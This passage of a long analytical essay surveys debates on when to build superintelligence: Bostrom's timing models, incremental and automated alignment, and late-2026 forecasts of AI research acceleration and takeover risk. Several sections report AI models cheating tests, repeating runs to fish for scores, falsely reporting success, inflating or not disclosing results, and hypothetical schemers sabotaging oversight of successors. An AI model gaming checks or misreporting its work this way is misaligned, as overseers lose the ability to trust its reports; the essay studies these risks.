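He also lets developers learn about the risk during the pause. They start out not knowing whether it is 1%, 99% or something in between, and they run a new test each time safety work has cut it by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails such a test 30% of the time. Developers should then launch when the evidence looks good enough rather than on a fixed date. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from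 15% to 11.5%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years. This assumes that the people in charge would act on a bad test result.

Near-AGI systems might help people make biological weapons or start wars, which would make a pause more dangerous. An effective treatment for ageing would mean that people alive today lose much less by waiting. If people could count on a 90% drop in age-related decline within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, since most people alive today would still be alive to benefit. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a treatment is. Replying to a similar comment, Bostrom said that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, but agreed that faster progress would be a good reason to take longer over AI.

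Bostrom is wary of most pauses in practice. One that comes too early could look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help. One that exempted national security could push AI development into military projects with less oversight. He finds a pause most attractive when a front-runner uses up its own lead, since this needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. But he wrote that leads were only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses that come out best in his models.

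A pause that someone must choose to end could also go on too long. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps deciding not to get into cold water today. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to benefit from waiting, each new group may find its own reasons to put off the launch.

### The people it leaves out

The most obvious objection is that the argument ignores everyone who might live in the future. Bostrom agrees that this matters. He told commenters that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. He says he may never do the analysis he postponed, which would count future generations.

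An older model, from Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), gives some idea of what it might show. Binder applies almost the same mathematics to the survival of humanity, weighing the risk of an unsafe launch against the background risk, the yearly chance that something else, such as nuclear war, wipes everyone out. In the formula above, m then stands for this background risk instead of the death rate. In Binder's example, safety work cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year. It is then best to launch when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%, compared with 19% when only people alive today count. Starting from a 50% risk, humanity would have to wait about 38 years instead of 9.

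Binder concludes that actors who mainly value their own survival will take bigger risks than are best for humanity. Sharing a safety technique could therefore backfire if it makes the risk low enough for a selfish developer to accept but still too high for everyone else.

Even modest concern for future generations can make people want a much longer wait. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran the basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, while the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. A small sacrifice reduces the risk so much because waiting slightly past the date that maximizes life expectancy shortens it very little. This is a serious problem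 for using Bostrom's dates as a guide, since most people care at least a little about what happens after they die.

### Most people's lives for a few longer ones

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk in his model can stand for the share of humanity that would die in a launch. A commenter pointed out that, on this reading, if a 97% chance of killing everyone is worth taking for a life expectancy of 1,400 years, then so is a plan that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% those long lives. Most people would find that plan monstrous. The commenter added that Bostrom's gamble is even worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the 3% who survived the plan could have descendants.

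Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. It ignores how benefits and harms are distributed, and his later models take more into account. He also thought there may be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to advance. Some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance beforehand.

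He is right that nobody should read the 97% as a recommendation. But launching at very high risk can still be optimal in his more cautious models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, even the risk-averse people in his model would launch while it was still 48%. The distinction between killing people and allowing technology to advance also doesn't help a developer much, because the developer would be launching the system.

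The models also assume that everyone who survives gets the longer life. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005. Bostrom leaves most questions about who benefits outside his paper. He also leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Including them would reduce how much risk is worth taking.

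### What people want, and who decides

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom accepted that concern for children favours waiting, but noted that people also love their parents, who would benefit from speed. He thought AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He said concern about the world ending belonged in the analysis he had put off.

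That last reply is a large concession, because living people's wish that humanity survive should count even for someone who gives no weight to people who don't exist yet. It is unclear how strong that wish is. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people asked about human extinction in the most straightforward way did not consider it uniquely bad.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes a similar point more angrily. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and thinks they would find the question crazy. He also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. If readers took Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing, he could say that he was only calculating what one moral view implies.

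Kulveit made the same prediction about how people would use the paper. Bostrom called it plausible and said the same was true of much of his other writing. His caveats are clear enough for a careful reader, but "swift to harbor" is easier to remember than a statement that the analysis supports no particular policy. Häggström was especially worried that Amodei would read the paper and feel encouraged to go faster, but Amodei has since called for a slowdown.

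Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he considers requiring everyone's agreement a bit too far, since that would amount to a ban. In the comments, Bostrom said that one can study the trade-offs without settling who ought to decide. He expected the real decision to come from processes that were neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, and thought the useful question was how people might nudge that decision.

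That explains why the calculation could be useful, but it doesn't give a company the right to take the risk on everyone's behalf. A majority vote wouldn't remove the conflict between the young and the old, because if the healthy voted to wait, the delay would harm the dying.

### The best chance to jump

In Bostrom's basic model, people can always launch later, but they might not be able to if wolajacy is right that a pause would cause a lasting slump in investment. The essay by wolajacy, published on 30 November 2026, cites a chart by Séb Krier in which progress no longer looks exponential after controlling for the amount invested. It also cites the markets' bad reaction to what wolajacy calls the "Jensen Huang crisis", after the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

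The simplified model can include this worry by replacing m with m + c, where c is the yearly chance of permanently losing the opportunity. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, a c of 5% shortens the best wait from nine years to less than two. Alternatively, the danger might come only at the start of the pause, when investors leave. Without that danger, the nine-year wait raises a person's chance of reaching the new era from 50% to 64%, so it is still worthwhile if the chance of losing the opportunity is below about 22%.

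On a person-affecting view, the loss doesn't have to be permanent to matter. Grace replies that people won't forget about something so valuable forever, but returning to it eventually would help future generations, not someone who is 70 now. At the death rate Bostrom uses, if a pause led to a 40-year slump, only about 37% of people alive today would live to see the end of it. The argument is therefore stronger on this view than it was against people who care mainly about the long-term future.

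The claim that a pause would scare investors away for decades still needs evidence, and a market panic is weak evidence. The timing and form of the pause would matter too. Bostrom thinks a pause would help most once AGI already works, and investors who abandoned AI because it might never pay off would have much less reason to leave at that point. Under a cap like Larsen and Dean's, companies could keep selling AI while they slowed its development, so investors would still have something to invest in.

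## Working safety out along the way, with the help of AI

Aschenbrenner's plan to sprint and then stop and Bostrom's "safety windfall" both depend on researchers learning much faster once they have very capable AI to study and to help them. Some safety researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic also expect to learn as they go, but from a steady series of models instead of a sprint. They think safety work can't be finished in advance, because much of it concerns systems that don't exist yet. They also think it doesn't have to be, as long as each system is only somewhat more capable than the last. Developers can then correct one model's faults before they build the next, and AI can do more and more of the correcting.

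### Preparing for what researchers can foresee

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), sets out Google DeepMind's approach. Developers can't wait for a disaster before guarding against one, so they have to prepare before they have clear evidence that AI could cause it. But they can't prepare for every danger they can imagine. Shah and colleagues therefore prepare for a danger if they can foresee how AI might acquire the capabilities behind it, and leave more speculative dangers for later. They plan for a system that does at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and set aside the new risks that superintelligence might bring.

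Shah and colleagues found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, and they weren't sure that methods which might offer stronger theoretical guarantees would be ready in time. They therefore preferred "anytime" measures, which developers can quickly add to the way they already train models. These form two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a model that has the right aims, using AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them to check alone. In case that fails, they also treat the finished model as an untrusted insider, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

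The plan relies on getting some warning. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI won't suddenly become far more capable if the computing power and research effort behind it grow gradually. They admit that if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that could replace all human labour, that system would very likely have some major unforeseen problem. If AI gets there in many steps, a mistaken assumption should show up while the models are still too weak to do permanent damage.

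This assumption doesn't specify how long the steps take. Suppose a dangerous tendency first appears in a mild form one generation before it could be catastrophic. If generations are six months apart, researchers have six months to deal with it. If automated research makes development 20 times faster, they have nine days. Progress would be equally continuous in both cases. Shah and colleagues accept that such an acceleration is plausible and could leave people very little time to react. They suggest that AI may then have to take over more of the safety work, so their plan also depends on automated research, even though that isn't its main subject.

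### Correcting one model before building the next

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, also defends working in steps. "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models," he says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Developers can find out which safeguards failed on each model and improve them for the next one.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso went further and quit his job in AI safety, because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. He argues that alignment is easier than expected because people can fail at it many times and still be fine. That holds only if no new model suddenly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thinks none will, because new models need enormous amounts of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and because progress so far has been extremely smooth.

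Researchers can deliberately try to produce a kind of misalignment in a model instead of waiting for it to appear by itself. They call such models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other species that biologists study. Experiments on them can show how easily the misalignment arises and which remedies work, and if a remedy fails, researchers lose only an experiment.

Recent experience has encouraged this school. As late as 2019, leading AI researchers were debating whether AI could ever learn human values. Systems like AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against themselves, and nobody knew how to teach human values that way. Models trained on vast amounts of human writing turned out to pick up a good understanding of those values. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes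 human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. But a model can understand human values without acting on them, and Irving, who works at Britain's AI Security Institute, still puts the chance at about 50%.

MIRI objects that nobody gets a second try at the first system able to take over. This objection applies even if capability grows gradually, because there is still a point at which a system first becomes able to do so.

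Leike acknowledges that developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because their models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, says that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are very superhuman, although the basic methods for using AI to oversee AI have worked better than he expected. Amodei also expects problems to be especially likely when systems go from being less powerful than people to more powerful, because they will then have many more ways to hide what they are doing.

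Garriga-Alonso would have to answer that no single model crosses the line alone. If every new system is only slightly stronger than dozens of others, those others can help people contain it. That is a reasonable hope as long as the others are aligned. But a developer usually trains its models in similar ways, so a hidden fault in the newest may also exist in the ones used to contain it.

Working in steps therefore seems to protect well against faults that appear in weaker models, such as flattery or cheating on tests. It gives much less protection against faults that stay hidden until a model could get away with them. Experience with the first kind doesn't show how common the second kind is.

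### Having each generation align the next

If people can't evaluate superhuman systems themselves, AI might help them do it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a common version of this plan. Bowkis and colleagues work at the AI Security Institute, and Irving is one of them. The plan has three stages:

1. Developers build AI agents that can do practical safety research, such as running experiments and designing tests, and confirm that the agents aren't scheming, which means secretly pursuing a hidden objective.
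2. These agents help to gather evidence that the next generation isn't scheming either. That generation does the same for its successor, with people handing over a larger share of the work each time.
3. Once the agents are better than people at all the relevant tasks, they take over the main responsibility for the research.

Under this plan, each generation has to align only a successor slightly more capable than itself, so nobody has to work out how to align a distant superintelligence. At every handover, people and agents together estimate the probability that the next model isn't scheming. They must also judge whether people will be able to assess that model's research, because the estimate for the model after it will depend on that research.

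A chain like this is only as good as its handovers. If each one has a chance e of going wrong without anyone noticing, the chance that n of them all go well is

P(all go well) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

Ten handovers with a 1% chance of failure each would all succeed about 90% of the time. With a 5% chance each, all ten would succeed about 60% of the time. This calculation overstates the risk from the early handovers, since people could still discover and repair a failure, but it may understate the risk from the later ones, because a misaligned model would be helping to assess its own successor.

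A scheming agent could sabotage the research. People and agents might also fail to find a way to align the next model, but they would at least know that they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about a third outcome, in which no agent sabotages anything, the research looks convincing, and everyone wrongly believes that the next model is safe.

### Why safety research is harder to automate

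They expect this because many questions in alignment are what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A task is fuzzy if experts can reasonably disagree about whether the result is good, and hard to supervise if people tend to misjudge the result in a consistent way. Crisp tasks, such as mathematical proofs, have results that people can check.

Most research that makes AI more capable has a clear measure of success. A developer trains a model, measures its score, changes the training and measures again. In alignment, researchers can't safely run the test that matters most, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internal workings. Someone then has to judge how far these results apply to the model that matters.

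Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose three tests would each miss a scheming model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases. But if half of each test's errors come from one false assumption that all three share, they will all miss it about once in twenty. Even if the report on each test is accurate, treating the three results as independent evidence would greatly understate the risk.

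People make such mistakes too. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed in an ether that carried light waves, until experiments and then Einstein's theory made them give it up. Science recovered from this mistake because it didn't kill anyone, but a wrong conclusion about a dangerous AI's motives might not leave time for a correction.

Bowkis and colleagues think research done by AI would contain errors harder to catch than human ones. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers don't notice. Some will be mistakes no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. Copies of one agent also share the same blind spots, so agreement among a thousand of them may be little more evidence than one copy's conclusion.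 And some arguments that a superintelligence is safe may be too hard for people to follow.

Current models already give some reason for concern. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time, according to developers' own figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues. People catch most such errors today because the work is still easy enough to check.

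If people insist on checking the fuzzy parts themselves, their own speed limits the whole effort. Suppose they must do a share f of the research at their own pace, while AI does the rest a times faster. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/a).

| Share that people must do | AI does the rest 10 times faster | AI does the rest 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times |
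| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 30% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |

As an invented example, if capability research needs people for 5% of the work and safety research needs them for 30%, very fast AI would speed up the first about 17 times and the second about three times. The more AI helped, the further safety would fall behind. Developers could avoid this by trusting the AI agents' judgement instead of their own, but that is when an undetected error would do the most damage.

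Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to handle tasks that people can't check. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that good judgement carries over. Or they could break a hard question into smaller ones that people can check, though nobody yet has a good method for combining the answers when the evidence overlaps. Bowkis and colleagues report minimal progress on training agents to do hard-to-check tasks reliably.

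### When the failure is easy to measure

AI is already doing well on the well-defined part of alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of AI agents ten faults to correct in small models that anyone can download. The faults included deception, flattery, cheating on the stated goal, and being tricked into helping with something harmful.

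Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the existing research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and posted the result for the other agents to see. They couldn't simply copy good behaviour from a stronger model. Three to five tests measured each fault, and the score for a test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

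(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that went from 40% to 70% would score 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so a method had to work on every test. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

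The agents reduced all ten faults but didn't eliminate them. In comparison runs on flattery, the full team of agents closed between 23% and 29% of the gap. Their methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had 2.5 years of experience on average and up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Giving new agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

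Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't fair. The human researchers submitted ideas they couldn't test or improve, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The scoring also put untested ideas at a disadvantage. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the checks on general ability and scored above zero, which a researcher might have fixed with even a few experiments. The study is stronger evidence that agents can search through methods very cheaply than that they have better ideas than people.

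Another experiment came closer to the plan of having each generation align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and brought the model's score on a simulated audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released, after full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, though it was trying to improve results on the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Chen and colleagues don't know whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

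The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often they reran the same method in case random variation gave it a higher score. A monitoring system caught these cases, and Chen and colleagues reported none of the resulting methods. They warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

They also expect progress on alignment to slow down. Some faults might appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. There is no test for a fault that nobody has thought of, so the agents would have nothing to work on.

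### When it takes judgement

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) looked at one of the fuzzy parts of safety research, deciding what is worth doing. They asked AI models to choose the better of two research proposals and compared the answers with those of experienced researchers. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, did best and agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Other human experts were estimated to agree with them on 77%.

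The human judgements came from ten safety researchers, who scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with high confidence. They estimated the human figure by checking how often researchers outside that discussion had scored the same proposal higher.

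Fable 5 got about 55 of the 92 pairs right (60%), while guessing would get about 46. That difference could be luck, because Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had been guessing independently, the best would still have reached about 60% between a third and a half of the time. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed more reasoning, which suggests some real ability. Several models changed their answers depending on which proposal came first.

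Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agentic ability, yet both scored near chance on these pairs. With so few pairs, the scores are noisy, but there is no sign that this kind of judgement improves automatically as models get better at other things.

The test has weaknesses that make it hard to say how far behind AI is. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and complained that Fable 5 had little room to think and no access to the web. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to useful results, so an AI that was right to disagree with the experts might score badly. People would have no easy way of knowing that it was right, which is the difficulty Bowkis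 and colleagues describe.

AI cannot yet do everything on the capability side. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of computing time on a specialised chip and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. Neither had seen the human method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

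GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, or 35% on a more generous count that ignored its slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models' reports made the results look better and more original than they were, so people had to check everything.

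Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of that method without disclosing it, but still didn't match the original. Models therefore still have trouble carrying out ideas, as well as coming up with them. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

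AI does better when the goal is narrower. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable had to train a small image-recognition system as quickly as possible. It cut the record by 7.6%, from 1.98 seconds to 1.828. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had found no improvement. Fable also exploited loopholes in the task, some knowingly, and people had to work out which part of the improvement was real.

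A clear score lets people discover a failure, but it doesn't guarantee success, since Epoch AI's task had one too. Epoch AI's researchers could rerun the numbers and see that Fable 5's method didn't help. If the same model had written an equally misleading report on whether its successor was scheming, they would have had no score to check.

### Work that can't wait until the end

*"Endgame Safety" for AGI*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that safety research is worth doing today, even if AI will do most of it later or researchers can do it properly only with nearly finished AGI in front of them. By "endgame safety" he means work done at the last moment, when people are already experimenting with systems that could get irreversibly out of control. He agrees that this work is important and unavoidable, since nobody can check a program for bugs before it exists.

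Byrnes objects to the inference that people should reach the endgame quickly so that they can start the safety work that belongs there. The endgame will come sooner or later, and researchers can do that work then. He compares bringing it forward by some number of years to having every safety researcher hibernate for that long. He wouldn't be surprised if 90% of the useful hours of safety work came in the endgame, but if people can do anything useful beforehand, having more time to do it helps.

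He also doubts that people should save their effort for the end. Researchers will know more by then, but they will be in a hurry, because somebody less careful may be about to deploy a similar system. Much of the work can't go 100 times faster with 100 times as many people. New concepts may take years to develop, and years more to be accepted by a whole field. Early results can also influence which kind of AI people build, and if researchers discover late that the whole approach is wrong, they may have no time to start again. Even with a deceptive system to study, they might think they had fixed it when they had only made it better at hiding its deception.

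Byrnes's hibernation argument works only if a later endgame is no worse than an early one, and some people think it would be worse. Byrnes mentions one such argument from Rohin Shah, who later became the first author of DeepMind's 2025 paper. Shah argues that if AGI comes early, it will have less spare computing power to use, so takeoff may be slower and the endgame longer. Byrnes thinks this relies too much on guessing which obstacle developers will meet last, and he expects that there is already more than enough computing power for a fast takeoff.

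A reader offered another argument that depends on automated research. If only three companies have the best AI and one of them cares mainly about safety, perhaps a third of all automated research will be on alignment. If developers wait two years and five less careful companies catch up, the share might fall to an eighth. This is a fair point, but those two years might bring laws or agreements that raise the share.

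AI agents weaken Byrnes's argument that people can't suddenly hire thousands of good researchers, since Chen and colleagues' agents are available in any number for $4 an hour. They don't yet weaken his argument about concepts and judgement, where AI has shown the least ability. Byrnes also acknowledged that the endgame might already have begun. That looks more likely now, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI is quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs. If the endgame has begun, hurrying towards it no longer makes sense, and Byrnes's reasons for not wanting to be rushed are reasons to make it longer.

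### A result that would show AI can close the gap

To show that AI can keep safety advancing as fast as capability, the agents would have to succeed where nobody had told them what to look for, not just score better on known faults.

Researchers could test this with model organisms. A team could train many models, plant hidden aims in some of them and keep secret which ones. Agents less capable than those models would then examine them, without being told what kinds of fault to expect, and estimate the probability that each was safe. The agents would have to be well calibrated, so that about 90% of the models they rated 90% likely to be safe really were. They would also have to miss almost none of the faulty ones. If they caught all of n faulty models, researchers could be 95% confident only that the agents' miss rate was below about 3/n. Showing that it was under 1% would therefore take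 about 300 faulty models. The faults would also have to be varied, because catching the same kind repeatedly would reveal little about whether the agents could catch others.

Researchers could test judgement about research plans in a similar way, by asking agents to predict which proposals worked when people carried them out. The agents could then prove the experts wrong. The test would also need to be much larger than 92 pairs. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) have already collected 1,099 machine-learning proposals to test whether models can tell if a research idea is sound.

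The agents would have to do this quickly, since an assessment that took a year would be useless if new generations were arriving every month. Their reports would also need to be honest about failures, unlike those that Owen and Bye had to correct. A fault that people plant may be easier to find than one that develops by itself, so even a perfect result would leave some doubt about the first system able to take over. It would still be much stronger evidence than anyone has now. Chen and colleagues have already had a weaker model correct a stronger one, and the natural next experiment is to have the weaker model find the faults as well.

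## How much time is left

Experiments like that take months to set up and run, and forecasters disagree about whether researchers have months or decades. They disagree partly because they are forecasting different events. The AI Futures Project mostly forecasts when there will be a *superhuman AI researcher*, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on its automated researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. Superintelligence would come later, though perhaps not much later. Full automation is another event, since it covers far more than AI research.

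### What METR found at Anthropic

Many forecasters changed their dates in November because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI, had the equivalent of two and a half people working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

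METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause this, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speedup.

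The 1.9 figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. dprkay (2026) replotted the scores in *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong and found that they also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The scores measure performance on well-specified tasks, so they provide little evidence about the kind of judgement that safety research needs.

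Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. The check could have shown whether safety research was getting a reasonable share of the extra speed.

According to METR, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was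 low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Why a doubling is a lot

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Her argument starts from the fact that AI improves through both more computing power and better algorithms. Say that algorithms used to contribute progress at rate a and computing power at rate c. If total progress doubles while c stays the same, algorithms must now be improving at

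2(a + c) − c = 2a + c,

which is 2 + c/a times their old rate. If computing power used to contribute somewhere between half as much as algorithms and the same amount, that comes to 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty.

Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, and researchers have no more computing power for experiments than they would have had anyway, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster. Cotra therefore estimates that researchers are now sped up about tenfold, as if each had ten days to work in for every calendar day.

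Anthropic's employees informally report a speedup of about twelvefold, which fits the tenfold estimate, but such reports can be too high. Anthropic admits in *When AI builds itself* that an eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, Cotra's steps imply that labour has sped up about threefold, not tenfold.

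### The short forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all now expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They take METR's results to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. These are some of the methods they used:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Run the AI Futures Project's model, keeping only outcomes that match a 1.7-fold speedup now | February 2027 |
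| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup that each point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of their speedup | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on data from one company over a short period, so an error in that data could shift most of them together. Applying METR's 80% to the lower figure of 1.4 gives a speedup from AI of only about 1.3. That would not be surprising, since Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

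Lifland and his co-authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The AI Futures Project has estimated that takeoff would last about a year and a half. Its odds for 2027 imply a faster takeoff, unless takeoff includes the automation already under way. Nikola Jurkovic, another forecaster, reads the evidence similarly, with a median near early 2028 for superintelligence if there is no slowdown.

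Christiano's one-in-three chance is that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will arrive within a year, again assuming no slowdown. He told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover in that year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was influenced by METR's finding and by the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month.

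Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, has changed his mind too. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In his November essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still has many of his earlier doubts. Current models can't learn the way people do, and GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. But he now thinks AI research resembles mathematics in having many results that are easy to check. AI could therefore become very good at AI research while still poor at most jobs, and then use that skill to fix its other weaknesses. He imagines as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

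Mowshowitz thinks some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### The longer forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks AI more competent than any human expert will probably exist before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who debated him in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), puts the chance at around 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

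They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving quickly without much more hardware or new data from the world. An explosion would require AI to find ways to use the same chips and data more efficiently, with each gain helping it find the next, until efficiency had risen by many orders of magnitude. Erdil sees too little evidence to give this more than a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo replies that once AI has fully automated AI research, weaknesses such as needing far more data than people do should disappear fairly quickly.

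Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and robots will be able to fold laundry at about human speed. He and Kokotajlo agree that even Erdil's odds make the situation serious enough to need a plan.

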